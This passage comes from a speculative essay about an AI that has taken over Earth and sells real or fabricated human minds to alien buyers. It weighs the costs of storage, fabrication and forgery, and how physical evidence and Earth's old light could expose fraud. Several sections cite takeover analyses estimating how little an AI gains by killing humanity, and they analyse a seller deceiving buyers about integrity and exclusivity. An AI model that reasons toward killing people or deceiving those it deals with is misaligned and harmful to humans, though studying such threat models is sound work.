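| Raw images | 1.6×10²¹ | 1.3×10³¹ | 4.8 billion tonnes |
| Images compressed 128-fold | 1.3×10¹⁹ | 1.0×10²⁹ | 37 million tonnes |
| Wiring map, Nowinski's highest | 9.5×10¹⁶ | 7.6×10²⁶ | 280,000 tonnes |
| Wiring map, basic | 6×10¹⁴ | 4.8×10²⁴ | 1,800 tonnes |

Storing even the raw images would take less than a trillionth of Earth's mass. The basic wiring maps of everyone alive would fit in a cube of silicon about nine metres on a side, and the seller could keep thousands of copies to guard against decay.

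It isn't clear which row would be enough to run a mind. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details matter, and point out that electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry that sets a synapse's strength. A basic wiring map might therefore leave out much of what made Marta who she was. Images with thirty chemical labels would need about thirty times the storage of the raw images, but that storage would still have only one part in 40 billion of Earth's mass.

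In a forum exchange about whether an advanced AI would keep humans around, one participant made a similar argument. They said that an AI running on star-sized computers would lose very little by wiping people out and keeping their genomes and wiring maps as a few yottabytes of data in cold storage, in case it ever needed to recreate them. A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes, so the bottom row of the table is about five yottabytes.

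### Delay

Keeping people alive takes more resources than keeping files. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans physically alive would use well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs eventually reach, and keeping them as uploads perhaps a trillionth. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion by killing people. Both think the loss from keeping people alive comes mainly from delay, since an AI that has to keep Earth habitable would industrialize slightly more slowly. Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month, and Christiano thinks a month is more likely than a year.

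A month's delay matters very little, as a rough model shows. Suppose the seller expands in all directions at a constant speed for a time *T*. If it starts late by *d*, the sphere it fills has a radius smaller by the fraction *d/T* and a volume smaller by about 3*d/T*. When *T* is a billion years, a month's delay loses a quarter of a billionth of the volume, and a delay of about three hours loses a trillionth.

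A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI might care about the galaxy rather than the fraction. This is a serious objection to expecting mercy for living people. If territories are as large as Hanson and colleagues estimate, and each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, even a trillionth of a territory would contain between 10,000 and 3 million stars.

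The objection is much weaker against stored records. The seller could launch its first probes on schedule and send the records after them, so preservation needn't delay the expansion. It would require only the scanning and a small fraction of one planet for storage.

### Inventing people

A fabricator first needs to know what humans are like, and human writing provides only part of that knowledge. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make up something plausible. The invented memory would make a reconstruction of the diarist inaccurate, but a fabricator can choose any childhood it likes as long as the buyer has no record of the real one.

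Neuroscientists already build models of brain tissue this way on a small scale. The Blue Brain Project modelled 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, without a wiring map of any actual rat. It placed cells at densities measured in experiments, connected them where their branches came close enough, and pruned the connections to match real synapse counts. One critic, quoted by Zanichelli and colleagues, described the aim as a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense". The software in *BRAINCELL modelling platform for stochastic nanoscale organisation and dynamic extracellular signalling* can also generate random populations of cells instead of importing reconstructions of real ones.

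To be a person, an invented bus driver needs forty years of memories as well as typical wiring. The most straightforward way to supply them is to simulate forty years of a brain's life. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simplified models of mouse neurons need up to 4 million operations per second per neuron. If human neurons need the same, eight billion forty-year lives would take about 3.5×10³⁶ operations. Today's AI chips perform roughly a trillion operations per joule, so this would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a hundredth of a second.

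If each microscope used 10 kilowatts, scanning everyone would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in a little over a second, about a hundred times more than fabrication with simplified neurons. But nobody knows whether simplified neurons are good enough. If a convincing mind needs a million times more computing, fabrication would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in two and a half hours, thousands of times more than scanning. Which takes less energy therefore depends mostly on how much detail a mind requires, and either would use a trivial share of the energy available to a civilization that had harnessed even one star.

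Fabricated minds that know each other also need consistent memories. A thousand villagers who all know each other form nearly half a million pairs, and each pair should agree about things like who lent whom a ladder. Real villagers mostly agree without any effort by the seller, because they lived through the same events. A fabricator that wrote each memory separately would have to check every pair for contradictions. It could avoid this by selling loners, or by simulating the whole village together, as in the case of Inês.

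The cheapest way to fabricate a mind starts from real records. A seller that had scanned 1,000 people, one in every eight million, would know a great deal about human brains. It could combine one person's temperament with another's childhood, change the names and places, and repeat this until the result was no longer based on any one person. Since the seller would already have 1,000 genuine records to copy, it would have a reason to do this only if buyers wanted more variety than the copies could provide.

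### Logical depth

One theory implies that nobody could make minds quickly from nothing. The physicist Charles Bennett observed that some objects are hard to explain except as the result of a long history. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he calls them logically deep and measures their depth by the plausible number of computational steps in their causal history.

The formal definition imagines a universal computer, one that can run any program, fed with random bits as its program. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that it eventually prints *x* and stops, and *P*ₜ(*x*) the probability that it does so within *t* steps. Then *x* is *t* deep with *b* bits of confidence if

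$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}.$$

With *b* = 20, this means a quick computation accounts for less than a millionth of the ways the computer could have arrived at *x*. A long string of zeros is shallow because a short, fast program prints it. A random string is shallow too, since there is no better way to produce it than to copy it out. Even a rock that has sat unchanged for a billion years is shallow, because a computer could skip through that history quickly. A fossil is deep because the only plausible way to get one is through a long evolution.

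Depth obeys what Bennett calls a slow growth law. *Feasible Depth* states it as "no fast process can transform a shallow sequence into a deep one". A process that involves chance might do so, but only with low probability.

Human minds are very likely deep. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces the abstract of Bennett's 1988 paper on logical depth, which gives the human body as an example of an object with internal evidence of a nontrivial history. A record of Marta would contain evidence of evolution, of the Portuguese language and of her own forty-odd years, so a seller that began with only random numbers couldn't produce her quickly.

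No seller begins with random numbers. An AI that people built and trained on their writing is a product of human evolution and culture, so it is presumably deep already. Under the slow growth law, a deep object can still produce others quickly. In Bennett's example, a single bacterium soon fills a bottle with descendants that together are only slightly more complex than it was. A seller with one real record could produce variations on it in the same way.

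The seller can also do the long computation. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett imagines replacing every accident in Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a simple program whose results look random. The complex objects in that substitute world would be about as deep as the real ones. By this measure, Inês could be as deep as Marta.

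The buyer also couldn't measure depth directly. Proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort, and nobody can prove that one is shallow. The buyer would rather know a mind's depth relative to whatever the seller had to work from, which Bennett also defines. For example, a slightly altered Marta is very shallow relative to Marta's record. But the buyer doesn't know what the seller had.

A more useful idea of Bennett's is that when separated objects share many accidental details, the best explanation is usually a common origin. Two newspaper dispensers in the same city contain the same text because their papers came from the same press, although nothing passed between them. If the buyer had an independent record of Marta containing *k* bits that nobody could predict, a seller that had lost all trace of those details would match them by luck with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For 40 bits, about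 the information in a twelve-digit number, the chance is about one in a trillion. More computing wouldn't help, because the details don't follow from anything the seller still knows.

### What each claim costs to fake

The costs differ a good deal among the five claims a seller might make.

| Claim | Cost of faking it | What could defeat the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Low with a sample of scans, much higher without one | Facts about human brains that the buyer knows and the seller has lost |
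| Membership | Low with a sample of scans, much higher without one | Outside records of the population, with details the seller has lost |
| Identity | Almost nothing beyond membership, if the person is unknown to the buyer | An outside record of that person, with details the seller has lost |
| Integrity | Almost nothing | Outside evidence of what the unaltered record contained |
| Exclusivity | The price of one more copy | Another buyer who reveals a copy |

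The seller can lie about integrity and exclusivity at almost no cost, even if every mind it sells is a real person. Attaching a name to a mind costs just as little when the buyer has never heard of the person. Making a convincing human mind is expensive, but the cost falls steeply once the seller has some real ones to study.

A seller that preserved everyone gains little by inventing more people. It has already made the scans, and skipping them would have saved only a minute share of its resources. It might still be tempted to fake people who died before anyone could scan them. More than 100 billion humans have lived, and even a complete archive of the living would contain no scan of Isaac Newton, so the seller could honestly offer at best a reconstruction of him.

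Preserving human minds was cheap, but a seller that kept none before the deadline can't get real ones now at any price. If it later learns that somebody wants them, it can only fabricate them, and it can't match accidental details that survive elsewhere unless it finds out what those details are.

A seller with a small sample of real minds may be the hardest to catch. The real ones would match any outside records of those people, and the seller can invent other plausible people cheaply. If it mixed 1,000 genuine minds with a million invented ones and chose which ones the buyer could check, every check would succeed.

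## Physical evidence from Earth

A doubtful buyer might ask for more than a file, such as a preserved brain, a rock from Porto or permission to visit Earth. Human investigators often catch liars with physical evidence, because most events leave more traces than anyone can remove. But the seller could probably alter objects atom by atom, and it would have had hundreds of millions of years to do so before the sale.

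### Why the past is usually hard to fake

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic explanation in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He defined a determinant of a fact as a minimal set of conditions that together guarantee the fact, given the laws of nature. A fact is overdetermined at a given time if it has more than one determinant at that time. Lewis suggested that later conditions overdetermine earlier facts on a huge scale, while earlier conditions overdetermine later facts only mildly, and he called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. Almost anything that happens leaves many separate sets of traces, each sufficient to establish it, but an event rarely has two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets strike a victim's heart at once.

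In his main example, Richard Nixon presses a button to start a nuclear war and a tiny miracle stops the signal in the wire, so there is no war. But Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying the image of his finger is heading into space. A perfect cover-up would have to remove all these traces, and each needs a different method, because whatever makes a pulse of current vanish won't rearrange the magnetized grains on a tape.

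The philosopher of science Carol Cleland has built a theory of historical science on Lewis's idea in several papers, including *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002). *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* (2011) gives the example of a volcanic eruption, which leaves ash, broken rock, magma and a crater. Geologists can infer the eruption from a little of this material, and an enormous number of different small samples would do. Cleland traces the asymmetry to two well-tested physical facts. Processes such as eruptions don't run in reverse, and waves spread outwards from their source.

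This is why scientists who find an unlikely combination of traces usually look for a common cause. They propose several and search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one of the proposed causes explains much better than the others. Geologists found iridium and shocked quartz together in a thin layer of sediment all over the world, and the only known event that explains the combination is the impact of a huge meteorite. Cleland holds that a common cause is likely in such cases but not certain.

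Adam Elga argued against Lewis's version in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Elga takes the state of the world at 8:05, shifts a few molecules in the pan, and runs the laws of physics backwards. Without the shift, vibrations in the air and pan would converge to throw the egg back into its shell. That requires such delicate coordination that the small shift ruins it. In the altered past, nobody cracked the egg. It began long ago as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan and gradually un-rotted into a fried egg, while Gretta acquired a false memory of cracking it. So the traces and the laws together are far from enough to guarantee that the event happened.

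A buyer needn't worry about un-rotting eggs, because pasts that contain them make up a tiny share of the possibilities. The objection defeats the claim that traces guarantee an event, but not Cleland's claim that they make it probable. It also shows that traces support a conclusion only together with some assumption about how they could have formed. Lewis noticed a version of this problem and replied that when a trace might have been faked, the determinant can include evidence that nobody had the means to fake it. That reply doesn't help the buyer, because the seller does have the means. The common cause of a thousand consistent traces of Marta could be either Marta or the seller.

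Philosophers also disagree about how many traces survive. Elliott Sober and Derek Turner argue that natural processes constantly destroy information about the past, and Turner gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something paleontologists would never discover. Cleland answers that most such processes only degrade information. Researchers have since found preserved pigment granules in a fossil feather and worked out the colour patterns of two small feathered dinosaurs. Stradis (2023) goes further and proposes a mechanism by which records persist while seeming to vanish. However, nobody was trying to hide the dinosaurs' colours, whereas the seller could look for the traces that would expose it and remove them.

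### How dating catches human forgers

Plants take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, from the air. After they die, the amount halves every 5,730 years, so the amount left indicates when they died. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s added a large amount of carbon-14 to the air, so anything made from plants grown since then contains an obvious excess.

Laura Hendriks of ETH Zurich and her colleagues used this excess in *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating* (2019). They tested the method on a folk-art painting signed "Sarah Honn" and dated May 5, 1866, which Robert Trotter had admitted at his trial to painting in 1985. The team took a canvas fibre and a paint chip weighing less than 200 micrograms, from a spot where only the oil in the paint contained carbon. They cleaned and burned the sample, turned the carbon dioxide into an ion beam, and used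 an accelerator to separate carbon-14 from ordinary carbon. The measurement needed only 10 micrograms of carbon, according to *Exposing modern forgers* (2019), an ETH Zurich release.

The canvas was consistent with the painting's claimed date, but the oil was not. *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* (Physics Today, 2019) reports that the canvas's carbon fitted any date from the late 1600s to the mid-1900s, because natural carbon-14 levels varied a lot over that period. The oil came from seeds harvested in either 1958–1961 or 1983–1989. Both periods fit because carbon-14 in the air rose to a peak and then fell, passing through the same level twice. Trotter had painted on an old canvas. A forger can reuse old pigment too, but he still has to mix it with fresh oil.

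Sometimes even a forgery's canvas is modern. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a 2019 French police investigation in which excess carbon-14 in the canvas fibres showed that two paintings, one Impressionist and one Pointillist, were forgeries.

Radiocarbon dating can also mislead. Hendriks, Hajdas and colleagues (2021) tested a portrait attributed to Modigliani and found that its paint seemed a hundred years older than its canvas. Repeated measurements gave the same result. The paint sample contained paraffin wax, which made it look older because the wax comes from petroleum so old that all its carbon-14 has decayed.

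A forger could do this on purpose. In 1985 the air contained roughly 20% more carbon-14 than before the tests, so replacing a sixth of the oil's carbon with carbon from petroleum would bring the level back to normal. Hendriks and colleagues identified the wax by its chemistry, but a skilled chemist could avoid that problem by building the oil molecules themselves from mixed carbon.

### A forger that can place atoms

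Trotter failed because he had to use materials with histories of their own. A seller that can put atoms where it likes can avoid this problem by choosing the isotopes, adding the right decay products and wearing down the edges. It still has to know the right values, but for a buyer who has never seen Earth, those values only have to match some Earth that could have existed. Trotter's picture had to match the real 1866, about which chemists have independent information.

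#### A preserved brain

A perfect forgery of Marta's brain would need around 10²⁶ atoms in a plausible arrangement, with the right isotopes. Jonas Frisén's group in Stockholm has used carbon-14 from nuclear tests to show that most neurons in the human cortex are about as old as the person. The carbon-14 level in the DNA of Marta's cortical neurons should therefore match the level from around the year she was born, while tissue that her body renewed more often should match later years.

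The seller could probably get nearly all of this right by growing a brain instead of assembling it. It could raise a human body from stored DNA, give it forty years of invented experiences and food with the right isotopes, and then preserve the brain. The cells would have normal scars and mutations because they would have lived for forty years. The result would be a biological version of Inês, and a biologist who studied her brain would find no mistakes.

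Age makes the buyer's job harder still. Carbon-14 dating only works back to about 50,000 years. After 100 million years, which is more than 17,000 half-lives, neither a real brain nor a forged one would have any of the original carbon-14 left. Potassium in the brain is also slightly radioactive, and over that time it would deliver very roughly 20,000 grays to the tissue, about 4,000 times a fatal dose, unless the preservation process had washed it out. If a brain that kept its potassium arrives in perfect condition, the seller must have repaired it, and the buyer has to trust the seller about what the damaged parts were like.

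#### A rock or an ice core

Geologists often date old rocks by the uranium in crystals of zircon, which take in uranium when they form but almost no lead. If λ is the decay rate of a radioactive isotope, then after a time *t* the ratio of decay products *D* to remaining parent atoms *P* is

$$\frac{D}{P} = e^{\lambda t} - 1.$$

Uranium has two long-lived isotopes that decay to different isotopes of lead at different rates. A crystal one billion years old should have 0.168 atoms of lead-206 for each atom of uranium-238, and 1.68 atoms of lead-207 for each atom of uranium-235. If the two ratios imply different ages, something has disturbed the crystal. A forger would have to set both ratios correctly and add the microscopic damage that each decay leaves, but a seller that can place individual atoms could do both without serious difficulty.

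An ice core is harder to invent because its layers record a sequence of years. The layers contain trapped air, volcanic ash and, in Greenland, lead pollution from Roman smelting. A perfect forgery would need a consistent history of climate and industry, and a second core from elsewhere would have to agree with it. The seller could meet both requirements by simulating one history and making both cores from it.

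But a seller that controls Earth would have no reason to forge either object, since it could easily get real ones. It could hand over a genuine rock from Porto along with fabricated minds, and the rock would not help the buyer tell whether the minds were real.

#### A whole planet

A forged Earth would contain about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Making everything consistent, including the fossils, the sediments, the Moon's craters and the orbits of nearby asteroids, would be harder than supplying the energy. Taking Earth apart against its own gravity requires about 2.5×10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in about a week, and reassembling it would release a similar amount.

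Editing the real Earth would be much easier. The seller would have to plant an employment record, a flat and some gossip to insert an invented bus driver. Removing a real one would require finding her traces, and Lewis's argument suggests that there would be a great many. However, little that a bus driver leaves behind would survive 100 million years, so the seller would have few traces left to remove.

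Even a perfect, untouched Earth is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would rule out only the more elaborate fraud of inventing the whole species. The buyer should worry most about a fraud in which humans lived and died, but the seller kept few or none of their minds and invented others later. Earth would then be just as genuine as if the seller were honest.

### Objects that have left Earth

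The seller has less control over objects that had already left Earth. Five spacecraft are leaving the solar system: Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons. The fastest, Voyager 1, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and is roughly one light-day from Earth.

That is a short head start. If a spacecraft travels at speed *v* and the seller sends a probe after it at speed *V*, a time *T* after the launch, the probe catches it after a further

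$$t = \frac{v}{V - v}\,T.$$

At half the speed of light, *t* is *T* divided by about 8,800. A probe that left today would need about two days to reach Voyager 1. If the seller waited a million years, the chase would still take only about 114 years. (These figures ignore the time needed to speed up and slow down.)

The seller would also know where to look because it would have the tracking records. If these gave Voyager's velocity to within a millimetre a second, the error in its predicted position after a century would be around 3,000 kilometres, ignoring small forces along the way. The Pioneers would be somewhat harder to find because they have been silent for decades. An alien buyer without tracking records would find the search far harder because it would have to look across the galaxy for an object the size of a car, so it would probably have to ask the seller for the location.

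Forging a Voyager golden record would be no harder for the seller than forging a rock. Each record's cover includes a small patch of uranium-238, meant to let finders work out how long ago the craft was launched. The seller could adjust the patch's decay products to match any age. It could also copy the record's contents, because people kept copies on Earth. They include greetings, music, pictures, and an hour of the writer Ann Druyan's brain waves compressed into about a minute. The brain waves are the closest thing aboard to evidence about a particular mind, but a fabricator could design a mind to fit them.

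An untouched Voyager would be most useful for evidence that nobody copied, such as a flake of skin that a technician might have left in a joint. If radiation had not destroyed the flake's DNA, a buyer could compare it with DNA from a preserved brain said to be the technician's. This would help with only a few people, and the buyer would still have to rule out that the seller had caught the craft and planted the flake.

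Meteorite impacts have also knocked rocks off Earth, and some have probably escaped the solar system. The seller has no tracking records for those, so it might never find them all. But the buyer wouldn't find them all either, and nearly all of them left before humans existed. The only things from Earth that the seller can never catch are those that travel at the speed of light, such as radio transmissions that had already left and the light that distant telescopes could use to see the planet.

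### Objects designed to resist copying

People have invented objects that are supposed to be impossible to copy, and two kinds might be able to authenticate a mind. One relies on the difficulty of manufacturing a disordered material, and the other relies on a law of physics.

#### Physical fingerprints

In *Physical One-Way Functions*, Pappu, Recht and colleagues (2002) proposed tokens made of tiny glass beads scattered through clear plastic. Shining a laser through a token produces a speckled pattern, which a computer reduces to a string of 2,400 bits. Scientific American reported that moving one bead by less than a micron changes about half of the bits, and that changing the angle of the laser gives a new string from the same token. The mailing-list post *unforgeable optical tokens?* quotes an estimate by Neil Gershenfeld, one of the inventors, that a penny's worth of the material holds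 about a terabit of information. Engineers now call such objects physical unclonable functions.

A token's issuer first shines the laser at it from many angles and stores the resulting patterns in a database. To check the token later, a terminal repeats the measurement at one of those angles and compares the result with the stored pattern. An alien buyer has no such database for anything on Earth, so it would have nothing to compare a measurement with. A database supplied by the seller would be useless, because the seller could make a new token and record its patterns.

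The security also depends on the forger's tools. The inventors expected copying to be extremely difficult with the manufacturing methods of the time. Pappu's doctoral thesis, also called *Physical One-Way Functions*, discusses how hard fabrication would be for an idealized universal computer with a "fabrication head" that turns descriptions of objects into the objects. The seller might have something close to that machine and, with the token in its possession, could map every bead and build a copy.

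A brain is a disordered material too, and its wiring would make an excellent fingerprint. If someone had measured a few thousand details of Marta's brain before the takeover and sent them to the buyer by a route the seller didn't control, the buyer could use those measurements as the database for checking the brain on offer.

#### Quantum money

The physicist Stephen Wiesner devised quantum money around 1970, but his paper on it, *Conjugate Coding*, wasn't published until 1983. Each banknote has a serial number and a row of particles, and the bank prepares each particle in one of four quantum states. Two of them, |0⟩ and |1⟩, give a definite result under one type of measurement. The other two, |+⟩ and |−⟩, are equal combinations (superpositions) of |0⟩ and |1⟩, and they give a definite result only under a different type. The wrong measurement gives a random result and disturbs the particle.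 The bank keeps a secret list of the states for each serial number, so unlike a forger, it knows which measurement to use on each particle.

Nor can a forger copy the particles without measuring them. Suppose a machine could turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩, where each pair of digits stands for two particles. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must treat a superposition as the sum of its parts. Given |+⟩, it would therefore produce

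$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|00\rangle + |11\rangle\big) \quad\text{instead of}\quad |{+}{+}\rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|00\rangle + |01\rangle + |10\rangle + |11\rangle\big).$$

The state on the left is not two copies of |+⟩, so no machine can copy all four states. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem. Imperfect copies are possible, but Abel Molina, Thomas Vidick and John Watrous proved in 2012 that a forger has at most a 3/4 chance per particle of turning one note into two that both pass. With 100 particles, the chance is at most (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

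If quantum mechanics is correct, this limit applies even to a superintelligence, but it covers only *unknown* states. After the takeover, the seller would have the bank's list and could print as many notes as it wanted, while the buyer would have no list. In later schemes, including one that Scott Aaronson and Paul Christiano proposed in 2012, anyone can check a note using public information. The buyer would still need to know that this information came from a human mint, since the seller could set up its own.

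Connecting the note to a mind is a further problem. A genuine quantum banknote in a box with Marta's record would prove only that the seller had a banknote. The record is ordinary data, which anyone can copy. Her preserved brain does have an exact quantum state that nobody could clone, but the buyer has no earlier description of that state and so wouldn't notice a substitute.

### An expedition to the solar system

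A buyer could refuse everything the seller offers and send its own expedition. At the distances estimated earlier, the trip would take at least 200 million to 1.2 billion years, and the results would take about as long to return. The expedition might find that the seller had used Earth for building material. If Earth were still there, the seller would in most cases have controlled it for longer than mammals have existed.

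The main advantage of going to Earth is that the buyer can choose where to dig. If the seller had made a detectable mistake at 1% of sites, 300 randomly chosen digs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The buyer would have to pick the sites after arriving and keep its choices secret. But a seller that had forged everything from one consistent simulation might have made no mistakes, and a seller worried about digs could melt the crust.

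An expedition could support the claim of typicality better than any other. Bones, teeth, mines and the foundations of cities could show that a species with human bodies and human technology had lived on Earth. If the minds on offer remembered having four arms, the buyer would know something was wrong. But the buyer could learn little from bones about how people thought, and the seller could have studied the same remains before inventing its minds.

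To establish membership and identity, buyers would need a match between a mind and some accidental detail in the ground. Suppose the expedition dug up a ceramic street sign from Porto with an odd spelling mistake, and Marta, without prompting, remembered laughing at it. Guesswork could hardly explain the match, but the seller might have read the sign first, or made it and buried it. If the buyer thinks a fabricator would manage one or the other nine times out of ten, the likelihood ratio in favor of a real mind is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the figure is one time in a hundred, the ratio could be as high as 100. The nine-in-ten figure seems much more realistic, because the seller would have had hundreds of millions of years to sift the whole planet.

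A buyer who lived nearby could get better evidence. An expedition that arrived a few centuries after the takeover might find legible documents, DNA and measurable carbon-14, and the seller would have had less time to examine them all. The buyer still couldn't check integrity or exclusivity, because the seller can edit Marta's file or sell another copy without leaving a trace on Earth.

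## What aliens could see in Earth's own light

Reflected sunlight and radio waves constantly leave Earth, and nothing the seller builds can catch up with them. A buyer that had recorded this light before the takeover reached it would have evidence the seller never handled. But few buyers would have such a recording, and it would show much less than they'd like.

### Why the seller can't catch old light

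Suppose the seller sets out for a buyer *D* light-years away at a speed *v*, written as a fraction of the speed of light. It arrives later than the light of its own departure by

$$D\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right) \text{ years}.$$

At 99% of the speed of light, a seller would reach a buyer a million light-years away about 10,000 years after that light. At half the speed of light, it would be a million years behind. Whatever left Earth before the takeover is further ahead still, so the seller can't block it, alter it or replace it. (These figures and the ones below ignore the expansion of the universe, which changes them only modestly at a billion light-years.)

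An observer has to be *N* light-years away to see Earth as it was *N* years ago. Anyone looking from 500 million light-years away today sees a planet without forests or people. The light of industrial Earth, counting from the steam engine of 1784, fills a shell about 240 light-years thick. That light takes 240 years to pass any given place, after which observers there can no longer see it.

A buyer that only thinks to check when the seller arrives is therefore too late. It can't ask a more distant colony to look either, because the request would never catch up with the light from the takeover. The buyer needs recordings that it or an ally already made for some other reason. If it photographed every planet once every thousand years, it would have about a 24% chance of having a picture of industrial Earth.

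An expanding buyer would get at least some warning. Hanson and colleagues point out that civilizations spreading more slowly than light see each other before they meet, and they give a formula for when. If two start at the same moment, a billion light-years apart, and spread at half the speed of light, the first light of the takeover reaches the buyer's frontier after about 670 million years. The two civilizations meet after a billion years, so the buyer has about 330 million years to prepare. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 2.5 million years. At either speed, the warning begins just as the last of the useful light passes the frontier.

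A nearby ally would see Earth far better but have much less time to act. An observer 100 light-years from Earth would see the takeover only a year before a seller travelling at 99% of the speed of light arrived. The observer would have to transmit its recordings outwards before then to save them. The seller couldn't overtake the transmission, which would travel at the speed of light, but a distant buyer would have to be listening when it passed.

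Light that left after the takeover proves nothing, because the seller controls what leaves Earth and could keep the cities lit and the transmitters running for centuries after the last person died. A visible change on Earth therefore gives only the latest possible date for the takeover, and a careful buyer would also distrust the last few decades before the change. The buyer would also need to have kept its archive out of the seller's reach since the two met.

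### How far away Earth's technology would show

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, asked how far away present-day instruments could detect present-day Earth. They counted a signal as detected when it was five times as strong as the noise. For radio, they assumed an hour of listening with the Square Kilometre Array, a large telescope still being built. For air pollution and city lights, they assumed 300 hours of observation with a planned six-metre space telescope.

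| Sign of technology | Greatest distance (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Radio uplinks to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Laser uplinks to distant spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air, at its 1980 peak | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| A transmitter like Voyager's | 0.97 |
| City lights | 0.036 |
| The extra warmth of Hong Kong | 0.0005 |

Astronomers use planetary radar to bounce powerful beams off asteroids and planets. Neither the radar signals nor the uplinks have had time to travel the distances in the table. The first radar beams are still less than 100 light-years from Earth, and none will reach the 12,000-light-year limit for thousands of years.

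The figures for uplinks and phones are less certain than the one for radar. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, put the range of a typical uplink at about 23 light-years, assuming an existing telescope and a signal spread over a wider band. Sheikh and colleagues assume a better receiver and a narrower signal, but they seem to understate the beam's strength. They give it an effective power of 965 megawatts, meaning it looks as bright as a 965-megawatt transmitter radiating in all directions. The dish and 20-kilowatt transmitter that Fan and colleagues describe would have an effective power of about 420 gigawatts. With that value, Sheikh and colleagues' formula gives a range of roughly 1,700 light-years. For phones, the formula gives about 0.8 light-years instead of 4 if the signals have the full 20-megahertz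 width that their paper mentions.

Sheikh and colleagues also left out the pulsed radars at airports and military bases, which they considered weaker than the uplinks. Preliminary results in the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) suggest otherwise. Airport radars add up to about 2×10¹⁵ watts, enough for a telescope like West Virginia's Green Bank Telescope to detect from 200 light-years away.

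An observer within range of an uplink would usually miss it, because the beams are very narrow. Fan and colleagues analyzed 20 years of schedules for NASA's Deep Space Network, the dishes that communicate with distant spacecraft, and found that its beams had covered about 15% of the sky. Most pointed along the plane in which the planets orbit. Observers who saw Earth and Mars line up and listened then would have had a 77% chance of catching a transmission to Mars, about 400,000 times the chance for a random observer at a random time.

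An observer in the plane of Earth's orbit can also see Earth pass in front of the Sun, when some of the sunlight shines through Earth's atmosphere and picks up traces of its gases. Kaltenegger and Faherty (2021), in *Past, Present and Future Stars that can see Earth*, used a catalogue of stars within 326 light-years to count those that have had this view in the past 5,000 years. They found 1,715, and human radio signals have already reached 75 of them. Because stars move, they can gain or lose the view. Ross 128, only 11 light-years away, had it for about 2,000 years but lost it some 900 years ago, well before Earth had any industry to detect. A well-placed ally therefore needs to be in the right direction as well as at the right distance.

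Aliens might have much larger instruments. Detection distance grows in proportion to a receiver's width, so picking up a planetary radar beam from a billion light-years away would take about seven billion times the collecting area that Sheikh and colleagues assume. Such a receiver would be some 15,000 kilometres on a side, a little wider than Earth. This estimate ignores the thin gas in space, which smears radio signals and would make detection harder. A civilization that had settled whole galaxies could build such a receiver, but radar beams are brief and narrow, so it would have to be pointed at Earth during the few hours when a beam arrived.

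### Mapping the planet

A map shows far more than a detection, but it needs a much larger telescope. The smallest angle a telescope can separate is roughly the wavelength of the light divided by the telescope's width. Several telescopes working together can match the resolution of a single one as wide as the distance between them, which astronomers call the baseline.

*Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (Turyshev, 2025) reviews conventional ways to photograph an Earth-sized planet 10 parsecs (33 light-years) away. A map just ten pixels across, with each pixel covering about 1,300 kilometres, would need a telescope 162 kilometres wide or an array of telescopes with a 133-kilometre baseline. A 100-square-metre mirror with a typical colour filter would collect only about four photons a second from the entire planet, or one every 25 seconds per pixel. Turyshev concludes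 that every existing or planned design falls short by a factor of 100 to 100,000. A camera within a tenth of the Earth-Sun distance of the planet could make the map, but getting it there would take another expedition.

From a billion light-years away, the same crude map would need a telescope about 33 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, or slightly more than Neptune's distance from the Sun. Catching one visible photon per second from each pixel would take mirrors with the total area of a square about 630,000 kilometres on a side. The mirrors could be spread across the telescope's full width, and at one gram per square metre they would weigh about as much as a small asteroid.

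#### Using a star as a lens

Nearby observers would need fewer resources if they used their own star as a lens, because any star's gravity bends light that passes close to it. For the Sun, the bent rays begin to meet about 548 AU away on the other side. A telescope there would see a planet directly behind the Sun as a ring around it, faint but far brighter than the planet would otherwise look.

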